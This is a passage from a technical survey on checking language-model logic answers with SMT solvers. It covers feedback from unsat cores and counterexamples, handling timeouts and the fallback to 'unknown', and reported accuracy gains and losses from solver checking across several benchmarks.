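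Sarkar attributes the drop from 79% to 7% to the core, but the longer message also told the model to leave its program unchanged if the problem was impossible, and the bare message did not. In Sarkar's worked example, a model has to color four regions that all border each other, using three colors. The core consists only of the obvious rule that neighbors need different colors, so it is hard to see what the model learned from it. The permission to leave the program unchanged may have mattered more, and a test that gave this permission without a core would settle the question.

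### Feedback from correction sets

Singh, Cassel and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, use correction sets to suggest a change, in addition to showing the conflict. Their system works in rounds:

1. A model answers a question, and the system splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The system translates logical and numerical claims into formulas, which Z3 checks against the premises. Language-model judges assess vague or commonsense claims.
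3. If the claims clash with each other, the system adds them one by one, starting with those it is most confident in, and sets aside any that cause a conflict.
4. The model sees the core and the claims set aside, and rewrites its answer without weakening the premises.

Starting with the most confident claims makes the system more likely to keep the correct ones, but an incorrect claim with high confidence can make it drop several correct claims. Singh and colleagues describe this pass as an approximation to a minimal correction set. The set it gives is in fact minimal, for the reason explained above, but it isn't always the smallest.

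With GPT-OSS-120B and up to three rounds, VERGE scored 91.7% on AR-LSAT, compared with 87.8% for step-by-step reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, it scored 30.5%, compared with 14.2% for step-by-step reasoning. On ProofWriter it scored 89.9%, well above step-by-step reasoning but below the 98.4% of Proof of Thought, which translates the whole problem into one program.

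The largest gain, from 32.0% to 84.7% on FOLIO, is the least convincing. The starting score is about what guessing among three labels would achieve, and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 40.4% under the same conditions, so something probably went wrong with the baseline. VERGE also used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as its judge, so some of the improvement may come from using a second model.

A comparison of different kinds of feedback within VERGE is more useful here. These are the scores for GPT-OSS-120B on two datasets, with averages over all six:

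| Feedback | AR-LSAT | ZebraLogic | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.7% | 91.0% | 74.5% |
| Without correction sets | 83.0% | 88.9% | 69.4% |
| Unsat core only | 89.4% | 85.3% | 67.1% |
| Only the verdict "unsat" | 89.2% | 72.5% | 63.0% |

On average, giving the model a core raised the score about four points above the bare verdict, and the full system scored about seven points higher than a core alone. The core added almost 13 points on ZebraLogic, a collection of grid puzzles, but 0.2 on AR-LSAT. Oddly, removing correction sets lowered the AR-LSAT score to 83.0%, yet reducing the feedback to a bare verdict lowered it only to 89.2%. The versions may have differed in more than their feedback, so the averages are only a rough guide to the value of each part.

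### When there is no core to send

A repair system can use unsat cores only when formulas conflict, which may be rare. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, gave four open-weight models 816 scheduling, seating and logic problems whose constraints arrived over several turns. After each turn, the model had to give an assignment that satisfied all the constraints so far. A separate step kept a list of the constraints, and Z3 checked both the list and the assignment.

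A repair method that sent minimal cores to the model beat the best alternative by 1.8 to 15.0 percentage points. But the list of constraints became unsatisfiable only 1, 212, 2 and 4 times for the four models, while assignments violated a satisfiable list between 5,300 and 12,089 times. When an assignment violated a satisfiable list, the model received a different message without a core, so cores cannot explain the gains for at least three of the models. After repair, 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were assignments that violated a satisfiable list. The witness test detects these errors and shows which constraints the assignment violates.

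Hall and Eiers tested feedback for satisfiable queries directly. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 65 questions about what the hemodialysis machine must do in a given situation. Z3 then tested whether the model's answer followed from the requirements and the situation. If it did not, the solver's witness was a counterexample: a state of the machine that met every requirement but in which the answer was false. The model had one initial attempt and up to five repairs:

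| Feedback after a rejected answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A generic rejection | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

First attempts were about equally accurate in all four conditions, so the difference came from the repairs. When given the counterexample, the model fixed all but one of its rejected answers.

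Part of this success comes from counterexamples that contain the correct answer. If the requirements force the alarm to be on and the model's answer has it off, the alarm is on in every counterexample, and the model only has to copy that value. The same solver supplied the feedback and scored the answers, so 98.5% is the share of answers that eventually passed its check, including any that were wrong because of a translation error. The experiment still shows that a model can act on a concrete state far more easily than on a rejection, but it doesn't compare counterexamples with cores.

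### Choosing between a core and a counterexample

The solver's answer decides which kind of feedback is available, since only unsat gives a core and only sat gives a counterexample. For a single label, this depends on the type of error:

| Model's label | Correct label | Example | Evidence against the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailed | unknown | q4 | counterexample: a = 10, b = 12 |
| contradicted | unknown | q4 | counterexample: a = 9, b = 11 |
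| unknown | entailed | q1 | core: P1, P2, not-q1 |
| unknown | contradicted | q3 | core: P2, P3, P4, r |
| entailed | contradicted | q3 | core: P2, P3, P4, r; counterexample: a = 9, b = 11, r false |
| contradicted | entailed | q1 | core: P1, P2, not-q1; counterexample: a = 9, b = 11 |

A counterexample shows that a label of "entailment" or "contradiction" doesn't follow from the premises. An unsat core shows that "unknown" is wrong when the premises prove or disprove the hypothesis. Wrongly answering "unknown" was by far the most common error in Canoğlu and Qara's tests.

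When the model's label is the opposite of the correct one, the checker has both a counterexample to that label and an unsat core, and the core is more informative. For q3, a schedule with a working projector rules out "entailed" but fits both "contradicted" and "unknown", while the core shows that "contradicted" is correct.

A counterexample is better than a core at exposing a premise that the translator left out, because a core can contain only formulas that are in the script. For example, the schedule with b = 13 revealed that P3 was missing.

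*VerifiAgent* (2025) reports that models editing their own wrong answers to logic puzzles did better with simple feedback than with detailed reasons and suggested revisions. But the detailed feedback came from a language-model agent and could be wrong, whereas a solver's core or counterexample is at least correct for the formulas.

Any repair can also damage a correct translation. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that when a language model reviewed and rewrote formal translations, it broke 11.8% of those that had given the right answer. Their own system broke 1.3%. It looks for errors with fixed rules and extra solver queries, and keeps a rewrite only if it reduces the detected errors. Its main weakness is that it can overlook missing constraints, because the remaining formulas usually run without conflict.

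## Timeouts, failed checks and the fallback to unknown

The solver produces a core or a counterexample only when it reaches a verdict. When it doesn't, the checker still has to report something about the label.

### Why a check ends without a verdict

After an undecided run, a checker can ask the solver for the reason. The SMT-LIB (2026) standard predefines two replies: `memout` when memory ran out, and `incomplete` when the solver's method doesn't cover every formula of that kind. Solvers can add others. The list in cvc5's *UnknownExplanation* includes a time limit, a resource limit and an unsupported feature. The reason suggests what to try next:

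| What happened | Possible cause | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Time or memory ran out | a hard search, such as the 30-stage job described earlier | a higher limit, a simpler encoding or another solver |
| The solver gave up | products of unknown quantities, or quantifiers | linear rules, or a separate copy of the rule for each person |
| The solver lacks a feature | an operation such as a cosine | another solver |
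| The solver rejected a command | a missing bracket or an undeclared name | a corrected script |

The same script can finish on an idle machine and time out on a busy one if its limit is set in seconds. The standard also defines an optional resource limit, a number that bounds the solver's work in units defined by the solver. Given the same limit and commands, a solver must return the same answer every time on the same machine.

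A rejected command is the most dangerous case in the table because the run can look like a success. Under the standard, a solver that meets a faulty command prints an error and then either stops or carries on as if the command had not been there. Z3 4.15.5 carries on, according to a session log on Hackage, an archive of Haskell software. Suppose that the translator misspells b in P3:

```
(assert (! (<= bb 12) :named P3))   ; nothing declares "bb"
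```

The solver prints an error and continues without P3, so the query for q3 ("the projector is broken") returns `sat`, as in the earlier example of a dropped premise. A checker that reads only the `sat` and `unsat` lines will then falsely report satisfiability. The checker should treat any error message as a failed run. If the solver supports `get-assertions`, the checker can also list the formulas in force and confirm that none is missing.

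### What a half-finished test settles

A test can establish a label even if one of its queries is undecided. When P is satisfiable, these are the labels that remain possible:

| P with q | P with not-q | Labels still possible |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | undecided | contradicted |
| undecided | unsat | entailed |
| sat | undecided | entailed or unknown |
| undecided | sat | contradicted or unknown |
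| undecided | undecided | all three |

One unsat result is enough to determine the label because the two statement queries cannot both be unsatisfiable when P is satisfiable. A sat result rules out only one label, because it shows either that q can be true or that q can be false, and leaves the other possibility open.

Suppose the query for P with q2 ("the first meeting starts at 11 or later") times out. The schedule a = 9, b = 11 satisfies P and makes q2 false, so q2 is not entailed, but it could still be contradicted or unknown. The half-finished test would therefore reject the label "entailed" but could neither confirm nor reject "contradicted", even if that label were correct.

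A checker can usually avoid the last row, because the witness for P shows that one of the two queries is sat, even if the solver timed out on both.

The table doesn't apply if the run on P is undecided, because an unsat result for P with q could mean either that q is contradicted or that the premises contradict each other. A sat result for either statement query shows that the premises are consistent, since its witness also satisfies P.

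Substitution can also sometimes settle a query after a solver answers "unknown". If the values the solver prints satisfy the formulas, the query is satisfiable.

### What a fallback to "unknown" asserts

Many systems report "unknown" when a check fails. This cannot cause a contradiction in a joint check, because "unknown" adds no constraint. But the label also means that the premises are satisfiable together with either the hypothesis or its negation, which is false if the premises settle the question.

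The fallback is easier to defend after a clash than after a timeout. As shown earlier, if the formulas are right, the fallback cannot remove a correct answer after a clash. A timeout is no evidence against the label, so the fallback can turn a correct answer into an error.

An invented example has 100 statements about one satisfiable set of premises, all translated correctly. The premises entail or contradict 60 of the statements and leave the other 40 unknown. The solver decides 94 statements, which the checker labels correctly, and times out on the other six. Of those six, three are entailed, two are contradicted and one is unknown.

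With the fallback, the checker labels all six "unknown" and gets five wrong. Its 55 definite labels are all correct, so their commitments are satisfiable together with the premises. The checker therefore gets a perfect score on every consistency measure described earlier, with a bundle that is consistent at every step and a revision cost of zero, even though the five wrong labels each imply a false claim of satisfiability.

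Suppose also that the model's own labels were right for four of the six undecided statements. Keeping them would give 98 correct labels instead of 95, because "unknown" is correct for only one of the six. The fallback improves accuracy only if "unknown" is correct for more of the undecided statements than the model's labels are.

Whether the fallback to unknown is conservative depends on which error does more harm in a given use. *SATIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) matches patients with clinical trials by translating eligibility criteria into formulas and then into database queries. It drops any criterion that it cannot safely turn into a query. This can only add matches, so patients see some trials that they cannot join but do not miss a trial whose formulas they satisfy. Here a false satisfiability claim leads to some extra screening, while the opposite error could hide a treatment.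 For someone deciding whether to hold the meetings with a broken projector, the false satisfiability claim is the worse error.

### Reporting that a label is not verified

The most direct alternative is a separate status, such as "not verified", for any label that the checker could not establish or reject. Automated theorem provers have long used such statuses. TPTP's *SZS Ontology* uses `NoConsequence` when the premises leave a statement open, and `Timeout`, `MemoryOut`, `Incomplete` or `SyntaxError` when a program stopped without a result. Its `Assumed` status records an assumed result and why the actual result was not established. A system that reports "unknown" after a timeout in effect assumes `NoConsequence` because of `Timeout`, but shows its users only the assumed result.

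The checker's code must also keep unknown separate from sat and unsat. A program that treats every result other than unsat as sat will make a false satisfiability claim after a timeout, and one that treats every result other than sat as unsat will report a proof that doesn't exist. *Formulog* (Bembenek, Greenberg and Chong, 2020), a programming language that can call SMT solvers, provides two functions, one of which returns true or false and fails if the solver cannot decide. The other accepts a time limit and returns "none" if the solver cannot decide, so the programmer can handle that case separately.

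A separate status also helps a system decide when to request a repair. FOL-Proof, Clark and Katz's translation checker, sorts failure reports into conclusive failures, abstentions and operational failures. An undecided comparison of two formulas counts as an abstention. The system requests a repair only after a conclusive failure, which makes sense because a timeout is not evidence that the translation is wrong.

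Some researchers leave undecided cases out of their results. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) gives Z3 30 seconds to decide whether two formulas are equivalent and excludes any query that times out. The exclusions have little effect there because timeouts occurred in only one of three datasets, in 0.4% of its instances. That dataset was the only one for which the solver received extra axioms, which probably made the queries harder. When timeouts are more common, excluding them can make a checker look better than it is. In the invented case, it would raise accuracy to 100%, although six users would get no answer.

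### Keeping the model's answer

A checker can keep the model's label and mark it as unchecked instead of falling back to "unknown". This preserves correct answers that the fallback would discard, but it also preserves the model's errors. In Canoğlu and Qara's tests, most wrong verdicts were "unknown" when the premises settled the question. Both methods give the same wrong answer in those cases.

Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, use a riskier version of this approach. Their system asks a model whether a set of requirements for a piece of text can all hold and, if so, for an example. Three requirements for an email address might be:

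- It contains exactly one "@".
- It does not end with a full stop.
- It has a full stop somewhere after the "@".

Python programs or an SMT solver check the answer. If the check fails, the model can try again until it runs out of attempts. If no answer passes, the system can return the one that satisfies the largest share of the requirements. For example, the email address "ab@@cd.com" breaks only the rule about "@", which is one of three requirements, so it would score two thirds.

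An example that nearly meets the requirements can be useful as test data, but using it as a verdict can be wrong even when the check was decisive. If the requirements contradict each other, every example breaks at least one of them, so returning the closest one as proof of satisfiability makes a false claim. Any answer kept after an unsuccessful check therefore needs a flag showing whether the check failed or did not finish.

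### More time, more solvers or a proof assistant

A checker can also make further attempts to decide the query instead of choosing what to report. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to do this on mathematical proofs that systems such as robots remain stable or stay out of unsafe states. A language model proposes a formula called a certificate, which must meet a list of conditions. To prove a condition, an SMT solver must search for a counterexample and return unsat, as in an entailment check.

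The solvers Z3, cvc5, Yices and dReal get 30 seconds per condition. If none of them settles it, the condition goes to the proof assistant Lean. A language model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model can revise it using Lean's error messages, for up to six rounds within 900 seconds. The model cannot change the statement to be proved, and the system rejects proofs with gaps or extra axioms.

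To compare the methods, Cao and colleagues used 81 certificates that the full procedure had already verified:

| Method | Verified, polynomial formulas | Verified, other formulas | Average time when verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers only, 900-second limit | 41 of 41 | 18 of 40 | 1.65 and 8.30 seconds |
| Lean only, 900-second limit | 30 of 41 | 34 of 40 | 512 and 638 seconds |
| Solvers first, Lean where needed | 41 of 41 | 40 of 40 | 2.49 and 239 seconds |

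Raising the limit from 30 to 900 seconds per condition let the solvers verify only one more certificate, 59 instead of 58. These formulas include cosines and other functions that rarely appear in a leave policy, so more time could help more with linear arithmetic. Still, it is worth testing a longer limit on a sample of timeouts before making every user wait for it.

A second solver helps when solvers support different formulas. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, Z3 proved two conditions and cvc5 proved a third. The fourth contained a cosine and unbounded variables. Z3 and Yices don't support cosines, and dReal requires bounded variables, so only cvc5 could attempt it, and it timed out. The model then tried to prove the condition in Lean, which accepted its third attempt.

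Some solvers also have their own inconclusive answers. dReal may return "δ-sat", meaning that a slightly relaxed version of the query is satisfiable. The original query may still be unsatisfiable, so Cao and colleagues treat this answer as undecided.

The 81 certificates had 296 conditions in total. Solvers proved 253 of them, and the other 43 went to Lean, including 13 after a timeout and 8 after a δ-sat answer. The combined method verified all 81 certificates because Cao and colleagues had selected only certificates that it could verify. Their full benchmark of 105 systems, where the model also had to find the certificates, is a fairer measure. The combined method succeeded on 81 systems, compared with 57 for solvers only and 60 for Lean only.

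Lean is too slow to be the first choice, but it is a useful last resort for an important label. It could prove that the premises entail or contradict a statement. A failed attempt would leave the label unverified, because failing to find a proof does not show that the premises neither entail nor contradict the statement. Cao and colleagues similarly record certificates as verified, rejected or unresolved.

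### A 30-second limit and two repair attempts

In Salla and colleagues' joint check, the solver has 30 seconds per query, and the repair version lets the model try twice to resolve a clash. If both attempts fail, the system drops the new commitment and changes its label to "unknown". It does the same after a timeout or when the solver cannot read a formula.

A user who sees "unknown" can't tell whether the model chose that label, the solver found a clash, the check timed out or the formula was unreadable. Only the clash is evidence against the model's original label. Salla and colleagues don't report how many checks timed out, so we can't tell how many of their "unknown" labels came from unfinished checks. Allowing one repair attempt instead of two lowered average accuracy only from 0.81 to 0.80 and the share of consistent bundles only from 0.91 to 0.89.

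They audited the formulas that the model had extracted from its answers and found eight faulty ones. They state that all eight triggered the fallback and so caused no false satisfiability judgements. This is plausible for formulas that the solver cannot read, such as the ones they describe with stray variables, which cause parsing errors and so trigger the fallback.

But a formula can be readable and still be wrong. Suppose the model wrongly labels q3 "entailed". The commitment should be r, which contradicts the premises, so the joint check should reject the label. If the extraction step gets the polarity wrong and writes "not r", the solver returns sat and the system accepts the label. The system doesn't fall back to unknown, and it wrongly treats the premises as allowing a broken projector.

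An extraction error can also remove a correct label. Suppose the model correctly labels q3 "contradicted", but the extraction step writes r instead of "not r". The solver then reports a clash, and the fallback replaces the label with "unknown".

A wrong label can also pass if the extracted formula omits part of the statement. Suppose the model labels "The second meeting starts at 11 or later, and the projector is broken" as "entailed", although the premises contradict it. If the extracted formula contains only b ≥ 11, it is consistent with the premises, so the label passes.

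These cases are plausible. Of the eight failures in the audit, four involved stray variables, three missing parts and one ambiguous polarity. At least the failures with missing parts or ambiguous polarity could easily have produced readable formulas, and even a stray variable causes no error if the script declares it. Salla and colleagues don't report what the solver returned for each failure. They are more cautious in their limitations section, where they write that faulty extraction can cause false sat and unsat results and that errors "typically" lead to the fallback.

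The size of the audit is also unclear. The text describes 100 cases, 25 from each of four domains, with eight failures. The table lists 40 cases per domain, with 38, 37, 37 and 36 correct, which makes 12 failures in 160. Some of the table's percentages don't match its counts. For example, 36 out of 40 is 90%, but the table gives 91%. The error rate is about 8% in both versions. If each audited case was a single commitment and errors are independent, about a third of bundles with five questions would contain at least one faulty formula.

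### Measures that expose overuse of the fallback

Consistency cannot reveal overuse of "unknown", but three other measures can help:

- Coverage is the share of statements for which completed solver queries established a label.
- Precision on "unknown" is the share of reported "unknown" labels that are correct.
- Recall on "unknown" is the share of truly unknown statements that the system labels "unknown".

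In the invented case of 100 statements, three policies give these results:

| Policy | Correct labels | Coverage | Precision on "unknown" | Recall on "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall back to "unknown" | 95 of 100 | 94% | 89% (40 of 45) | 100% (40 of 40) |
| Report "not verified" | 94 of 94 | 94% | 100% (39 of 39) | 98% (39 of 40) |
| Label everything "unknown" without a check | 40 of 100 | 0% | 40% (40 of 100) | 100% (40 of 40) |

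All three policies are perfectly consistent. Overusing "unknown" raises recall for that label, and only coverage and precision reveal the overuse. Coverage has to be calculated from a log of the solver's results, because a count of final labels would treat all 100 statements as answered under the fallback policy.

Salla and colleagues report only F1, which combines precision and recall, for "unknown". For DeepSeek-R1, F1 rose from 0.60 with direct answers to 0.69 with the simple joint check, then fell to 0.66 with repair. Scores for the other four models followed the same pattern. The increases are encouraging, but F1 alone doesn't rule out overuse of "unknown". In the published version of their data, "unknown" is correct for 55% of the questions, so labeling everything "unknown" would give a precision of 0.55, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.71. That is higher than any score in their main results,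 although their experiments may have used a different mix of questions. Reporting precision and recall separately would show whether the label was overused.

Precision on "unknown" can be low because the solver timed out or because assumptions are missing from the formulas. In Wang and colleagues' tests on non-disclosure agreements, missing assumptions caused many of the false "unknown" labels. A longer time limit would not correct these errors, so a checker should record why each run was undecided instead of inferring the reason from the labels.

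A company checking its own policy usually has no answer key, so it can't measure precision or recall. It can still measure coverage, and it can rerun a sample of timeouts with a much longer limit to count how many statements turn out to be entailed or contradicted.

### Letting a program report the label

After the solver finishes, many systems have a language model report the result to the user. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) gave five open-weight models small propositional formulas with verified solver verdicts and asked them to state the conclusion. With a neutral prompt, four always reported the verdict correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. In another test, DeepSeek-R1-8B tried to solve the formula itself instead of repeating the verdict, and it usually ran past the ten-minute limit.

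A reversal rate of 1.7% is low, but there is no reason to accept it when a short program can make the conversion without error. Huang and Deng recommend computing the answer directly from the verdict and leaving the model out of this step. They tested only formulas that Z3 could decide, so their rule needs only two cases. A label checker must also handle undecided runs:

```
def report(p, with_q, with_not_q):
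    if p == unsat or (with_q == unsat and with_not_q == unsat):
        return "premises contradict each other"
    if with_q == sat and with_not_q == sat:
        return "unknown"
    if sat in (p, with_q, with_not_q):   # the premises can all hold
        if with_not_q == unsat:
            return "entailed"
        if with_q == unsat:
            return "contradicted"
    return "not verified"
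```

The three inputs are the solver's results for P alone, P with q and P with not-q. Any error, timeout or other inconclusive answer counts as neither sat nor unsat. A complete program would also stop with an error on the impossible combinations described earlier.

A model can still explain the result, as long as the program inserts the label. If the query for P with q2 times out, the message could read: "Not verified. The solver reached its 30-second limit. The first meeting does not have to start at 11 or later, because it can start at 9 with the second at 11. The solver did not determine whether the first meeting could start at 11 or later."

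## What solver checking adds to accuracy and when it is worth using

Checking with a solver corrects some of a model's wrong labels, but it also makes some correct ones wrong when a problem is translated into logic incorrectly. The most useful experiments therefore compare labels with and without a solver on the same problems.

### Letting a prover revise only "unknown"

Canoğlu and Qara made this comparison for the system described earlier, in which Prover9 checks single steps of a model's proof and then tries to settle statements that the model labeled "unknown". These are the average accuracies of five models:

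| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning, no prover) | 80.9% | 87.0% | 65.0% | 99.5% |
| Whole-problem translation, prover decides | 77.5% | 97.2% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Model's own proof and verdict | 82.3% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 99.9% |
| The same verdicts after the prover's revisions | 88.4% | 96.8% | 78.8% | 100% |

The last two rows start from the same model outputs, so the difference between them is due to the prover, which added about 6 points of accuracy on FOLIO, 9 on ProofWriter and 14 on ProverQA. Translating the whole problem was slightly more accurate than the other methods on ProofWriter, which has simpler sentences, but less accurate than chain of thought on FOLIO.

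Weaker models gained the most. On ProverQA, the revisions raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 52.9% to 78.1%, but Qwen 3.5 Flash's only from 74.3% to 78.6%.

Most of the benefit came from retrying "unknown" labels, and less came from checking the model's steps. One variant ran the prover on the premises alone, without the model's steps, but still revised only "unknown" labels. It averaged 90.3% accuracy over the four benchmarks, compared with 83.6% before any revision and 91.0% for the full system. On FOLIO, it scored 86.9%, about nine points more than whole-problem translation, which uses the same translation module and prover but lets them decide every label.

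The full system made the 326 correct and 52 incorrect changes described earlier. Only 19 of the incorrect ones spoiled a correct label, and the other 33 replaced one wrong label with another. The restriction to "unknown", which Canoğlu and Qara call a gate, works because the models' definite labels were much more reliable than their "unknown" labels. This table gives the share of each label that was correct:

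| Source of the label | Dataset | Entailed | Contradicted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own verdict | FOLIO | 88.3% | 94.7% | 72.2% |
| Model's own verdict | ProofWriter | 99.4% | 100% | 72.8% |
| Model's own verdict | ProverQA | 88.9% | 93.2% | 49.4% |
| Whole-problem translation | FOLIO | 90.7% | 98.8% | 66.6% |
| Whole-problem translation | ProofWriter | 100% | 100% | 92.1% |
| Whole-problem translation | ProverQA | 82.0% | 98.5% | 59.8% |

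On ProverQA, a model's "unknown" labels were right only about half the time, so even an imperfect prover could improve on them. The definite labels needed much less correction.

Canoğlu and Qara also tried removing the gate. Among 2,500 definite verdicts, the prover confirmed 2,412, overturned 13 and could not settle 75. The 13 changes corrected three labels and made seven correct labels wrong.

The gate leaves confident errors uncorrected. The error rates imply that about 83 of the 2,500 definite verdicts were wrong. Removing the gate corrected few of them, partly because the right label for about 54 was "unknown", and this system overturns a definite label only by proving the opposite one. The three-query test could expose such errors with a pair of witnesses, but it would also reject correct labels whenever the translation lacked a premise.

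A gate should target the mistakes the model usually makes. On the non-disclosure agreements that Wang and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly erred by labeling open statements "entailed", so a gate that reviews only "unknown" labels would miss most of the model's errors.

### Letting a solver break ties

Disagreement among models can also show where a check is likely to help. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, tested this on 960 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Half were valid, and many had absurd content, because models tend to confuse what is believable with what follows. Five classifiers, built from three models and several prompts, voted on each syllogism. Z3 decided only when the vote was 3–2:

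| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.4% |
| Z3 on 3–2 votes, otherwise the majority | 94.3% |
| Z3 on 3–2 and 4–1 votes, otherwise the majority | 91.7% |
| Z3 always | 74.7% |

Z3 overruled the majority in 30 of the 76 votes that split 3–2. It was right in 19 of those cases and wrong in 11, a net gain of eight correct answers. If each override were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so the evidence for a gain is weak. There is much clearer evidence that giving Z3 more authority lowers accuracy.

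All 11 wrong overrides labeled a valid syllogism invalid. In one of them, the model probably mistranslated the premise "Under no circumstances is a flower a tree". Such an error usually removes an entailment and rarely creates a false one. Used alone, Z3 was right on 97.6% of the invalid syllogisms but only 52.2% of the valid ones. These rates imply that its "valid" verdicts were correct about 96% of the time and its "invalid" verdicts only 67% of the time.

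This suggests accepting Z3's verdict only when it proves validity. The accuracies for each group imply that only about five of the 30 overrides were of this kind, all of them correct. The other 25 or so included the 11 errors and about 14 corrections, so the stricter rule would have been safer but improved accuracy slightly less.

### Where translation lowers accuracy

Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, had five models answer the same questions in text and through SMT-LIB scripts that Z3 ran. On two of the four datasets, the accuracies were:

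| Model | ProofWriter, text | ProofWriter, SMT | FOLIO, text | FOLIO, SMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 40.6% | 75.4% | 90.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.0% | 66.6% | 90.1% | 56.3% |
| o3-mini | 88.9% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.6% | 58.0% | 93.3% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2% | 49.4% | 92.5% | 52.0% |

SMT helped three models on ProofWriter, by up to 34.8 points, and hurt all five on FOLIO, by up to 44.5 points. FOLIO's sentences are more natural and harder to translate, which is a more likely cause of the losses than a need for outside knowledge. FOLIO supplies the premises for its puzzles, although the paper's abstract describes the largest loss as being on "factual" tasks. On StrategyQA, whose questions require general knowledge, four of the five models also did worse with SMT.

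These models date from 2025 or earlier. The newer ones in Canoğlu and Qara's tests lost only 3.4 points on FOLIO when they translated the whole problem instead of using chain of thought, but this comparison is rough because the experiments differ.

Ganguly, Singh and colleagues also tried to detect bad translations by sampling several scripts for a question and measuring how much their grammatical structure varied. On ProofWriter, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones very well for o3-mini (0.93, where 0.5 is chance) but was almost useless for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (0.54). Anyone relying on such a signal therefore has to test it on their own model first.

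Some problems don't suit SMT. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) tested rules with exceptions, where a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. On one such benchmark, SMT translations scored 35.8%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, while translations into a logic language designed for exceptions scored 92.9%. On large grid puzzles, SMT did better than that language in a comparison without reference material. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found that solvers help with constraint problems that need repeated backtracking, while chain of thought is better for short deductions and unstated knowledge. But solvers don't always help with constraint problems, since one of Sarkar's two models did better with chain of thought.

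A gain in a solver experiment may also come from having the model write formulas. *In the Mood for Inference* (Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds, 2025) tested Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Zephyr recognized 73.7% of contradictions between comparative sentences when answering directly, and 94.9% when it wrote formulas first and then chose the label itself. The theorem prover Prover9 found none of the contradictions from the same formulas. But with sentences about quantities such as "all" and "some", writing formulas lowered Zephyr's accuracy on statements whose correct label was "unknown" from 96.9% to 29.2%. A fair test of a solver should therefore include a condition in which the model writes formulas and chooses the label without a solver.

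### How often a passed check means a right answer

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, checked the reasoning behind answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their system translates each step into a formula, and Z3 tests whether it follows from earlier steps and from premises that a model draws from the source text or common sense. An answer passes only if every step does. The last column here follows from their other figures:

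| Dataset | All answers: correct | Answers that pass | Passed answers: correct | Other answers: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| SARA (tax law) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

On ProofWriter, passing the solver check is good evidence that an answer is right. In biomedicine, answers that pass are only three percentage points more accurate than the model's answers overall, and rejecting every answer that fails would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

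Feng and colleagues then let Claude revise reasoning that had failed verification. On ProofWriter, the revisions made the reasoning easier to verify but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of answers that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of passed answers that were correct fell from 94.1% to 90.1%, and overall accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

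Pei, Du and Jin (2025), in *FoVer*, report separately how many scripts ran and how often those gave the right answer. They used GPT-4o as the translator and let it add common knowledge as premises. For StrategyQA and MuSiQue, the task was to judge whether reasoning written by other models was logically correct:

| Dataset | Model without Z3: correct | Scripts that ran | Correct when the script ran | Correct overall |
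|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 43.5% | 91.0% | 98.4% | 89.5% |
| FOLIO | 72.4% | 96.1% | 73.8% | 70.9% |
| StrategyQA | 79.2% | 71.7% | 82.6% | 59.2% |
| MuSiQue | 55.0% | 80.8% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

The 20-point loss on StrategyQA arises because Pei and colleagues counted every failed script as a wrong answer. If the model is as accurate in those cases as in the rest, a checker that kept the model's label when a script failed would score about 82%, a gain of two or three points.

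Some of the apparent solver errors were mistakes in the answer key. Pei and colleagues examined a few ProofWriter questions labeled "unknown" for which Z3 had proved a definite answer, and found that Z3's answers were correct. When they counted every definite answer to an "unknown" question as correct, accuracy on the scripts that ran rose to 100%. This scoring is too generous to estimate reliability, because it would also accept a wrong answer that Z3 proved from a faulty translation.

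### Training a model to use the solver

Sequent-Prover, the project by Ganguly and colleagues that trains models to run their own Z3 queries, shows that a model's skill with a solver can improve a great deal. They sampled many attempts from a teacher model and kept those that reached the right answer and included a working, non-trivial script based on the question. The students trained on these attempts, then on pairs of better and worse ones. Each model made four attempts at 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks:

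| Model size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | All four attempts right, before | All four right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% | 91.7% |
| 9 billion | 94.8% | 97.7% | 85.8% | 93.4% |
| 27 billion | 99.1% | 99.5% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

The untrained models could already call Z3, so these gains come from training, not from adding a solver. The small model improved most, from 65.7% to 86.9% accuracy on 180 held-out problems from six datasets. The 27-billion-parameter model had almost nothing left to gain.

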